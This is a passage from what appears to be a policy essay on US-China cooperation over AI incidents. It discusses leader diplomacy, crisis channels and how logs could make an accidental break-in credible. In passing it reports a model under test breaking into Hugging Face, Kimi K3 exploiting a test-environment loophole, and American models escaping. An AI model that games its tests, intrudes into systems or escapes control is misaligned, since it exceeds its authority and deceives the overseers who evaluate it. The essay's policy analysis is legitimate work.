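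Trump and Xi's relationship is harder to assess. They had met three times in 2026 by late November and expected to meet again in Miami in December. Bessent said their relationship now defined ties between the two countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But they fought a trade war in 2025, so their warmth may reflect their interests more than it shapes them, though it does make an early phone call more likely.

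That kind of stability could end when the truce expires on 10 January 2027, or when either leader leaves office. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the September agreements put more weight on working-level contacts, which could make stability last longer. The 1972 agreement on naval incidents supports this, because the US and Soviet navies kept meeting under it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But an AI channel run by the Treasury Department and China's trade negotiators would be much more exposed to the next tariff dispute.

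The break-ins probably influenced what the governments agreed more than whether they agreed. The two sides had already promised to talk, and several weeks of alarming disclosures gave them something concrete to discuss. Sun told AFP that both powers were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks, which made cooperation more urgent. This outcome gives modest support to the hope that warning shots will help.

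### If the model had been Chinese

Chinese models have the same kinds of flaws. The American firm Frontier Security found that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, and a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder warned that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy". Thorbecke thinks a more serious incident involving Chinese AI is probably a matter of time.

If a model under test at a Beijing laboratory had broken into Hugging Face in July, in the same way and with the same results, investigators might have traced the attack to Chinese servers. The evidence that nobody had ordered the intrusion would have been in China. American officials would also have learned that a Chinese model could carry out such an attack, so the event would have been a capability surprise as well as an accident. Bessent already considered China's progress the greatest risk in AI, and orders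 against Chinese software already existed.

China could have used an alert channel to say that the break-in was an accident, but whether Americans believed it would have depended on the evidence sent with the message. Suppose, using invented figures, that Washington thought an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If China would send a prompt denial after 80% of accidents and 60% of attacks, receiving one would raise Washington's estimate of the chance of an accident only to 57%. If China would also hand over the laboratory's logs after 80% of accidents but could fake convincing ones after only 10% of attacks, receiving them would raise the estimate to 89%. The channel therefore needs to carry evidence as well as reassurances.

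A Chinese company would have good reasons to withhold its logs. The logs might reveal how it trained the model, and an admission would help Americans who wanted to ban its products. The most likely result would have been a ban on Chinese models, tighter chip controls and a suspended dialogue. A crash program seems less likely, since even the spying campaign, a deliberate attack, had not led to one. Deaths, or a crisis over Taiwan in the same month, would have made a crash program more likely.

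An American model breaking into a Chinese system may be the more likely accident, because American laboratories have the most capable models and several of their models have already escaped. Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe that nobody in Washington had ordered the break-in. The United States could make that decision easier by choosing now which laboratory records it would be willing to show Beijing.
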